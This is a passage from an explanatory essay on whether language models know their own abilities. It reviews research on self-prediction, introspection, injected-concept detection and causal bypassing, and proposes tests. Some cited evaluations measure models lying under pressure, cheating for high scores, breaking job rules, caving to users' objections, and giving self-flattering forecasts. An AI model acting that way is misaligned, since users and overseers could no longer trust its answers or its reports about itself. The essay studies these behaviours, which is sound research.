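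The models also got better at predicting the probabilities of their possible answers, although the training examples showed only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". Training Llama 70B on its own behaviour cut the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, whereas training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3.

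In another experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict itself, then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model relying on a fixed description of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour, like the network whose answer about its arithmetic stayed the same while its arithmetic improved.

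Models did not have this advantage on every task. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether a user's hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama 70B predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

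Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its answer by internally running the calculation that would produce it, which would work only for short answers. Singh and colleagues agree that this would involve privileged access, but they do not agree that it would show second-order computation, in which a model represents its own internal states.

### Predicting oneself and predicting a twin

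A model may also predict itself well simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Suppose a woman predicts which film other people will choose by asking herself what she would choose. She will probably do better with her twin than with a stranger. If she predicts her own choices no better than her twin's, her success in predicting her own is no reason to think she has special access to facts about herself.

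Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this with 21 models, a few of which were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. The researchers used pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference for the first sentence by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them:

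ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Song, Mahowald and Hu also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly its answer favoured S₁. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such effect. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but its own probabilities had no further advantage once the researchers controlled for similarity. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25.

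They got the same result when they asked models which of two words was a better continuation of a text. The result held even for random strings of words, where no continuation is correct, so a model could not do well just by knowing the right answer.

They suggest that similarity may explain Binder and colleagues' results too. It could even explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour, since the changed model resembles itself more than it resembles the old one. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), thinks that models do predict themselves better than they predict others, because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that this does not show explicit awareness of how they process information.

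The two sets of results may also be compatible. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train any model to predict itself, and Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves badly before such training. The training may have taught them to report information they already contained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for this by defining the privileged access hypothesis as a claim about what models can do "under appropriate elicitation".

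### Guessing one's own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's example of introspection involved a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. They had a model write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low, which it did correctly.

Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated this experiment with four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked the models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. When the researchers compared only clearly high and clearly low temperatures, the models' judgments were no more accurate than chance, and no better for their own sentences than for those of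 other models.

Temperature is an unusually difficult test, however. The software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the network can detect it only through the tokens that come back. It would have to detect that the software kept picking tokens it had given low probabilities. A model could fail this test and still have access to other internal states, including any that track its chances of success.

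### Tests without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report more positive results from models that had no training in self-prediction. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the model's own response;
- predicting what the model would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- working out which of five similar questions led to a given response;
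- writing clues to a secret word, so that a fresh copy of the model can guess it.

Models usually predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If models had no advantage in predicting themselves, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.021).

The advantage of self-prediction seems to vary by task. Naphade and colleagues list an average score for self-prediction next to the scores of ten models. The self-prediction score is about 6 points above the average of the ten on the dilemmas and 2 points above on predicting words, but about 4 points below on matching responses to questions and 1 point below on clues. They also did not control for similarity between models, which could easily help in a game where one copy of a model writes clues for another.

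Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked a question more closely related to ability, which was whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what a model did. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two of its variables were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. A model that could predict this effect would know something about when it can read code.

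Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer such questions about themselves and each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. In a related experiment, training a model on its own behaviour greatly improved its predictions, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and just read the conversation. The direct comparison involved only two small models, so larger ones might do better.

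### Asking about the model or about AI in general

Users often want to know how a model tends to behave rather than how it will answer a single question. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own tendencies on nine evaluations, covering subjects such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating to get a high score, and breaking the rules of a job. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of the leading three both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in all.

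Each evaluation consists of many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when a user objected. They then had the model predict its rate for each condition and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, which is high when the model predicts higher rates for the conditions that have them.

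The table compares predictions that models made about themselves with predictions from other sources that had the same information.

| Information available | Model asked about itself | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's results in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28, from a different model with the same results |
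| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

More information led to better predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact test questions, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be due to chance, but a model with useful private information should have done better when the question was about itself.

Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether each model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. With the exact test questions, the correlation was +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. The average of what other models predicted about *themselves* correlated more strongly with a model's behaviour, at +0.35. Averaging several forecasts tends to cancel out their errors, which makes this comparison less informative, but it still shows that much of the information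 in these predictions was not about any particular model.

Models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they had the exact test questions, the difference was 9 points. On the evaluation of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. This tendency may contribute to the overconfidence that other researchers have found when they ask models about their chances of success.

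The leading models' descriptions of themselves were not clearly more accurate than those of the smaller models. The difference in correlation was +0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest advantage is still possible. Reasoning helped two of the three leading models predict their own behaviour from the test questions, but it also helped them predict the behaviour of AI agents in general.

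Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. In Binder and colleagues' result, by contrast, predictions followed the changed behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's answer to a single prompt exists inside the calculation that produces it, so training can connect a report to it, whereas a rate across many prompts does not exist in any single calculation. If this is right, a general ability will be harder for a model to report than a single answer, because having the ability means succeeding reliably across many queries.

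### General difficulty and individual ability

One of the nine evaluations measures ability, apparently by how well a model does in different academic subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation in each evaluation was specific to a model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's results and the average results of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 98% of c, the share is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04. The measured share was roughly this for ability, compared with up to 0.97 for some evaluations of whether models follow a company's policies.

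The models found largely the same subjects difficult, so a model that knew which subjects are hard for models in general could have forecast almost perfectly where it would do well. When the models were given the exact questions, their forecasts about themselves had a correlation of +0.43, and their forecasts about AI agents in general had a correlation of +0.40. The lack of a clear difference is only weak evidence against privileged access, because privileged access could have added so little to the forecasts.

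This does not show that the models knew how well they would do. When they were given only a description of each subject, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of +0.06 with their results. The average results of the other models had a correlation of +0.83 with those same results. Accurate information about which subjects are hard for models would therefore have let them make much better forecasts, without any special knowledge of themselves. They either lacked this information or did not use it.

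The 4% figure also does not mean that the models were equally able. Suppose one model scores 40%, 50% and 60% in three subjects, and another scores 70%, 80% and 90%. Their results are perfectly correlated, so the model-specific share would be zero, yet the second model is 30 points better in every subject. A correlation ignores this difference, which is often what a user most needs to know. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 missed this kind of difference when they gave the same estimate for the websocket task.

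Averages over whole subjects also hide differences on individual questions. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions that only one of two models got right. They found a small private signal for facts and none for mathematics, and the same pattern held in a model with 32 billion weights. But the signal was in the activations, and they did not test whether the models could report it.

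### What a model would do and what it could do

A model can predict its behaviour correctly and still be wrong about its abilities. For example, a model that declines requests for malicious code may correctly predict that it would not write any, although it could if it tried. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations are about what models would do, so the very low average for self-reports is mainly evidence about how well models know their tendencies.

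Even when a model tries to answer a question, predicting its answer is different from predicting whether that answer will be correct. Binder and colleagues treat forecasts of success as a variant of self-prediction, but point out that whether an answer is correct depends on facts the model can't access directly. A model might be certain that it would date a treaty to 1712. To know whether it can date the treaty correctly, it would also need to know whether 1712 is right, and its only source for this may be the memory that produced the answer.

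Self-prediction can still set an upper limit on the chance of success. If only one answer is correct, a model cannot be right more often than it gives its most common answer. So if a model correctly predicts that its answers will be spread evenly over five dates, it can infer that its chance of success is at most 20%. But if it correctly predicts that it will always answer 1712, its chance is either 0% or 100%, and the prediction does not show which.

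A model may be able to predict whether it will succeed at a task without predicting what it will write, just as a beginner at chess can know that he will lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves he will play. So although Binder and colleagues' models failed to predict their own behavior when the outputs were long, we don't know whether they could learn to predict their success on long tasks.

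Few experiments have directly tested whether models predict their own success better than others can. Binder and colleagues describe the results of an early comparison between models by Kadavath and colleagues as mixed but generally positive. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

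These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama answered about 78% of such questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right about as often as either model. An AUROC would better measure whether either model could distinguish the questions Llama answered correctly from the ones it got wrong.

When Xiao and colleagues also showed the models Llama's responses, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, an advantage that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined performance records of eight models. It judged those models' answers an average of 2.2 percentage points more accurately than separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained only on the record of the model it was judging.

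## How an accurate self-report is produced

Suppose a user asks a model whether it can work out 17 × 24 without writing out any steps, and the model correctly answers yes. It could have produced that answer in at least four ways:

- Inference: models of its kind can usually multiply two-digit numbers, and it treats itself as one of them.
- Recall: training has stored a link between questions about its arithmetic and the answer "yes".
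- Covert running: it calculates 408 before it answers, then reports that it can do the sum.
- Self-monitoring: some state inside the network represents how its own calculation is going, and the answer depends on that state.

A test of accuracy would give all four the same score, but they provide different kinds of knowledge.

### What each route can tell a model

A model can infer what systems like it are able to do, but this gives it knowledge of its own ability only if it has good reason to think it is typical. A model can also infer facts about itself from the text in front of it, as models did when they judged their sampling temperature by the style of a sentence.

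Most people know their blood group by recall, because somebody tested it once and they remember the result. This is knowledge of a fact about oneself if the source was good. A network can also store an answer about what it is able to do, but that answer can go out of date because a network's abilities, unlike a person's blood group, can change.

Self-monitoring could give a network more current information about what it can do. Suppose one part of the network estimates that 17 × 24 is about 400, while another part calculates 4,080. A state that registered this mismatch as a fault in the network's own calculation could lead it to answer "no" when asked whether it can do the multiplication, even if similar models can. This would be second-order computation, in which a system represents its own states as well as using them. The state would at least track success. If the network also used it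 to plan, choose tasks and explain itself, there would be good reason to call it a belief.

The table shows how each route would respond if fine-tuning damaged the model's arithmetic, so that it now calculated 17 × 24 as 398.

| Route | Knowledge of ability it can give | Answer after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | A belief about systems of its kind, which is true of the model if it is typical | Still yes |
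| Recall | A belief about itself, if the source was good and is up to date | Still yes |
| Covert running | A new belief about this one sum | Yes, unless it can check the result |
| Self-monitoring | A signal of likely success, and perhaps a belief | No, if the state reflects the damage |

### Finding out by doing the task

If a model answers "Can you solve this?" by first solving the problem, it finds out that it can, but it is less clear that it already knew this when the user asked.

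According to Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, the philosopher Gareth Evans thought that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts you would use to decide whether there will be one, rather than inspecting your mind. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world. Alex Byrne, in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, interprets it as an inference from "there will be a third world war" to "I believe that there will be a third world war".

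Someone who infers "I believe there will be a war" from the premise that there will be a war reaches a true conclusion even if there is no war, because nobody can draw a conclusion from a premise without believing it. On its face, this is still a terrible inference. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes it as puzzling that the method produces knowledge at all, since political turmoil in Eastern Europe is evidence about war and not about anyone's beliefs.

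Covert running also replaces a question about oneself with a question about something else, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting self-report is true. If the model wrongly calculates 398, it can truthfully report that it believes the answer is 398, but "I can do this sum" is false. A model that reported it could do a sum whenever it arrived at an answer would report this for nearly every sum, so its reports wouldn't distinguish the sums it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

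The method works better when the model can check its result. Finding two factors of 391 takes some searching, but once the model has 17 and 23, a single multiplication confirms them. It then has good reason to believe it can solve the problem. It may have no comparable check for the date of a treaty.

Even then, the model may not have known beforehand that it had the ability. Gertler objects to the transparency method because considering a question can create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. A woman who has never thought about a third world war may make up her mind when someone asks, so she doesn't learn what she believed before the question. Similarly, a model that has just factored 391 knows that it can factor 391, but until then it had only the ability and a way of finding out about it. This knowledge comes too late for a user deciding whether to start a task, because the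 model has already done the work.

A model that relied entirely on covert running would have no general belief that it can do easy sums. To find out whether it was good at sums, it would have to do a lot of them. One might object that people also count as knowing things they would have to work out. A woman surely knows that she can add 20 and 30, even if she would run through the sum when asked. But she also has a general belief that she can do easy sums, so she could give the same answer without doing this one.

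A single run is also weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts and can recognise a correct solution. Once it has solved the task covertly, it can be almost certain of success if it keeps the solution, but its chance is still 30% if it has to start again.

Binder and colleagues think their models also predicted their own short answers by covertly running the task. Singh and colleagues argue that this is not second-order computation, because the model derives the prediction from an ordinary answer, not from a representation of how it produced that answer.

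### Describing a tendency that training instilled

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries or writing insecure code, and then asked the models to describe themselves. None of the examples contained a description of the tendency, but the models often described it correctly. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues ran similar experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). When asked questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, a Gemma model trained on risky choices described itself correctly every time. A Qwen model trained on insecure code did so in 85% of its responses.

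These reports concern what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. A model that writes insecure code might also be able to write secure code. The experiments are still relevant to ability because they show that a model can acquire an accurate self-description without anyone giving it one.

However, the description may not depend on the tendency it describes. Suppose a shopkeeper enters a price in the till and prints the same price on the shelf label. The label is accurate, but it will not change if somebody changes the price in the till. Morris and Plunkett, in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call the equivalent problem in language models causal bypassing. Training changes both an internal state and the model's report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. They quote Betley and colleagues, who had already acknowledged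 that the reports and the behaviour might be separate effects of the same training data.

Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the activations. With a suitable vector, the models described themselves about as accurately as after fine-tuning (100% of responses for risk and 87% for insecure code). Lindsey takes an earlier result of this kind as evidence that such reports come partly from introspection, since the model had no other source for them. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent, which could lead the model both to pick the risky lottery and to output "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. Asking the model what a stranger prefers could help distinguish these explanations. If it called the stranger risk-seeking too, its answer about itself would be poor evidence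 of introspection.

The vectors for risk and insecure code were also nearly unrelated. Adding a risk vector to a model in the insecure-code test produced a correct self-description only about 20% of the time. These results count against a general faculty for detecting one's own tendencies, although such a faculty could receive different signals about different tendencies.

### Reporting randomly chosen preferences

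Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report something more precise. They invented 100 characters' preferences, such as Macbeth's taste in flats. Each character chose between options that differed in five ways, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

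total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here x is how much of an attribute an option has, on a common scale. To take only two attributes, suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and distance from the shops a weight of −40. A flat that scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for distance gets 72 − 32 = 40. One that scores 0.5 and 0.2 gets 40 − 8 = 32, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they had the models make new choices and estimate how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best explained the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about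 flats cannot explain the result. The models also could not have looked back at their choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Training also raised the correlations for new characters, whose preferences the models had not learned from fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

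This rules out inference from common knowledge, but not recall of a stored fact. A person who read 50 of Macbeth's choices might get the impression that he likes high ceilings, and could later report this without examining how she makes decisions on his behalf. Fine-tuning could have stored a similar fact in the network. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have disposed the models to report the weights accurately without any "looking inward". The improvement with further training does not rule this out, because the models may have become better at expressing stored facts as numbers.

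### Computation shared between deciding and reporting

Recall would be less of a worry if the report and the decision came from the same part of the network. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau proposed looking for this directly in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3 models on choices like Macbeth's, again without training them to report the weights. The largest model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

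When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version of the model also lost its preferences five to six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. In a smaller model, restricting training to the first 10 to 20 of 40 layers made the reports more accurate.

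The researchers next built 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then compared the two lists using cosine similarity. If two parts contributed 3 and 1 to choosing but 1 and 3 to reporting, the similarity would be

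(3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6

On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical patterns, accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method cannot yet show whether an individual model is accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description for unrelated reasons. A high score is evidence that the report and the choice have a common source, but that source could be a stored fact about Macbeth.

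A more direct test is to change the state and see whether the report changes with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned small models to report how active one of their own units was on a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the unit's value with another number, the reports often stayed the same, especially for units in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information.

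When the researchers then included replaced values in training, the reports followed the replacements much more closely and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. A model can therefore learn to read one of its own states, but training it only to give correct reports may teach it something else. Even a model that reads a unit correctly might not be introspecting. Song, Lederman and colleagues suggest that a shortcut to the value of a single unit would intuitively not count as introspection, perhaps because the state is too low-level.

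### Detecting an injected thought

Morris and Plunkett wrote that Lindsey's concept injection was the only experiment they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while it did something else. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

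Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The publicly released models that Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its success.

Lindsey also inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model apparently compared its reply with its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word.

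Other experiments suggest that models can detect injections without reliably identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 4% and 54% of injections but correctly named the concept only 1% to 14% of the time. When it named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related concepts. Injections also made Qwen more likely to accept absurd suggestions. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

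In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that normally denied that a concept had been injected, even though its middle layers contained signs of the injection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its responses also carried 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to mention it, whether or not the model has recognised it.

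In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections into its activations. Some features respond to unusual activations and suppress other features that make the model answer "no" by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly declines to answer by default until it recognises a familiar name. Before its final stages of training, Gemma lacked this mechanism and claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. When the researchers suppressed the model's tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%.

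Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In some trials, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When asked to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt, and neither, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

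A model may be aware of a thought even if it mistakes the thought's cause. Someone can notice that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing where she heard it. Singh and colleagues accept this. They conclude that the reports do not specifically track changes to the model's activations, and that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the reports.

### Why privileged access is not enough

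Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. They show why privileged access is necessary by re-examining experiments in which models learned, from examples in a prompt, to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one experiment, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, such as by stating that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three levels described how strongly its activations favoured the true answer. Gemma 3 27B predicted 48% of these labels correctly. A simple classifier given only the model's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted 57% correctly.

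In another experiment, the labels Llama had to predict came from its own activations as it read about right and wrong actions. When Singh and colleagues derived new labels that were unrelated to the meaning of the text, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. The original labels described internal states, but the model could have inferred them from the meaning of the sentences, without introspection.

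To show that privileged access is not *sufficient*, they imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a list of activations exceeds a threshold. Suppose the list is normally (6, 8), which has a length of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the threshold is 12. If researchers add (3, 4), the list becomes (9, 12), with a length of 15, and the rule correctly reports the change. The argument is then:

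1. The rule can report interventions accurately, using information that someone who sees only the text lacks.
2. The rule does not represent the network's states as such. It only connects a length to a sentence.
3. Introspection in the strong sense requires a representation of one's own states.
4. Therefore, accurate reports based on privileged access are not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense.

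Premise 2 is open to dispute. The rule's signal seems to meet Harding's three conditions for representation, since it carries information about interventions, produces the report, and might give a false alarm. So perhaps it does represent the network as altered.

Unusual cases make this less convincing. If an intervention changes (6, 8) to (8, 6), the length is still 10 and the rule outputs nothing. If the activations are naturally (5, 12), their length is 13 and the rule reports an intervention that never happened. Both errors occur because the rule responds only to length. Although length is a property of the network's own states, responding to it isn't enough to make the signal second-order, since every layer of a network responds to properties of earlier activations. If it were enough, a model that judges whether a film review is positive would be introspecting too.

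Singh and colleagues say they have no decisive test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes something a representation. They suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the network also uses for other purposes such as hedging its answers, and that does not simply follow one cue. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly distinguishes a change that merely pushes the report towards certain words from a report that represents the change. It adds a third possibility, that the intervention alters how the model interprets the question.

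*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues for a more generous interpretation, in which detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of metacognition, and models process this information further and regulate whether to report it. The mechanism in Gemma also has more than one stage, which is evidence against a direct link from the injection to the word "yes". But a threshold rule could have several stages too, so this does not establish that any stage represents the model's own processing.

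### Does knowledge of ability need introspection?

Even if this argument is right, a model might still know what it is able to do. A woman who believes she can swim a mile has a belief about her own ability, not about her other mental states, and she may have formed it by swimming a mile last week. Similarly, "I can solve this problem" attributes an ability to the model without describing any of its activations. The model could know this from test results, just as it could know its release date.

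Even a threshold rule might be good enough. Suppose a network computes a score like those from success probes and declines a task whenever the score falls below a cut-off. If the score stayed accurate across many kinds of task and changed when the network's abilities changed, its accuracy would not be luck. Whether the score amounted to a belief would depend on how widely the network used it. The score would not have to represent the network's activations as activations.

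Lindsey notes that Claude's mechanism for recognising familiar names seems to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A model can therefore answer questions about what it knows without inspecting that knowledge. This can lead to errors, as when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. A signal from the retrieval itself might have shown that the model had no suitable paper to name.

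Training might provide better signals. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, compares reports of internal states to proprioception, the sense by which people know where their limbs are without needing a theory of their muscles. He trained models to report facts that researchers can check, such as which of a network's specialised components handled a particular word, or how uncertain the network was about the next one. He does not require second-order computation, because he thinks it is as hard to establish as introspection itself.

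A success rate is harder to sense than the position of an arm because, as Blandfort and Pawar suggested about other rates, no single calculation contains it. A model could at best sense something that usually accompanies success, such as low uncertainty, and would have to learn from experience how far to trust it. Second-order computation would matter more if the user asked *why* the model expected to fail. A model can use a rule that responds to unfamiliar names to warn that its answer will probably be wrong, but it can't report that it is guessing unless it represents how it is producing the answer.

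## Which test fits which kind of knowledge

A model's statements, choices and activations can all contain information about what it is able to do, and a test of one can miss information in the others. Three hypothetical models show how much the results can differ.

### Reporter, Chooser and Carrier

The three invented models receive the same 100 tasks, each framed as a contract that pays a dollar for success and costs a dollar for failure. All three can do the same 50 tasks and fail the other 50, so their success rates are identical.

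- Reporter gives a 90% chance of success to 50 tasks, of which it can do 45, and a 10% chance to the other 50, of which it can do 5. It accepts every contract anyway.
- Chooser gives 80% to every task. It accepts 45 of the tasks it can do and 5 of the tasks it can't, and declines the rest.
- Carrier also gives 80% to every task, and it accepts them all. But a probe fitted to its activations gives 90% and 10% to the same tasks as Reporter does.

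| Measure | Reporter | Chooser | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate (actual success rate 50%) | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score of the estimates | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| AUROC of the estimates | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC of the choices | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Profit | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| AUROC of a suitable probe | 0.90 or more | 0.90 or more | 0.90 |

Reporter gives the solvable task the higher estimate in 2,025 (45 × 45) of its 2,500 pairs of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Another 450 pairs are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. The same calculation works for Chooser if accepting counts as a higher score than declining. A probe should succeed on all three models, because Reporter's estimates and Chooser's decisions both come from their activations. We therefore can't use a good probe result to identify which of the three models we are testing.

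If knowing what one can do means having a true, well-founded belief about it, Reporter seems the best candidate. Its estimates are accurate, but it accepts contracts that it rates at 10%, which casts doubt on whether it believes those estimates. It might believe them and care more about being helpful than about money. On the dispositional reading, only Chooser knows what it can do. Philosophers who think a belief is a broad cluster of dispositions would put Reporter and Chooser somewhere between believing and not believing. If any internal state that tracks success is enough, all three models have the knowledge. If the network also has to use that state, Carrier doesn't qualify until somebody finds something the signal does.

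Theories of know-how do not distinguish between the three. A Rylean would say all three know how to do the same 50 tasks, provided they succeed flexibly enough. If Boylan is right that such know-how includes knowing that one can do the task, even Carrier may know what it can do, and none of the scores in the table would show this.

Some people with brain injuries resemble Chooser. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* describes patients who deny that one side of their body is paralysed but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. A doctor would conclude from their answers alone that they were unaware of the paralysis, but might conclude from the tasks they avoid that they knew about it.

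### Tests and controls

The table lists a suitable test for each kind of knowledge, with the control that makes a good score informative.

| Kind of knowledge | What to measure | Control needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how as an ability | Success on many versions of a task | Versions that defeat memorised answers and shortcuts | Success disappears when only the wording changes |
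| Know-how as knowledge of a method | The internal steps that lead to the answer | Alter one step and predict the new answer | Similar tasks turn out to rely on separate memorised answers |
| Belief about one's own abilities | Estimates made before an attempt, in several formats, and their use in plans | Ask the same questions about AI models in general; limit reasoning | The estimates stay the same when the ability changes |
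| Disposition to act within one's limits | Choices to attempt, decline or get help | Vary the stakes; use tasks that only one of two models can do | The choices ignore the stakes, or fit another model's abilities just as well |
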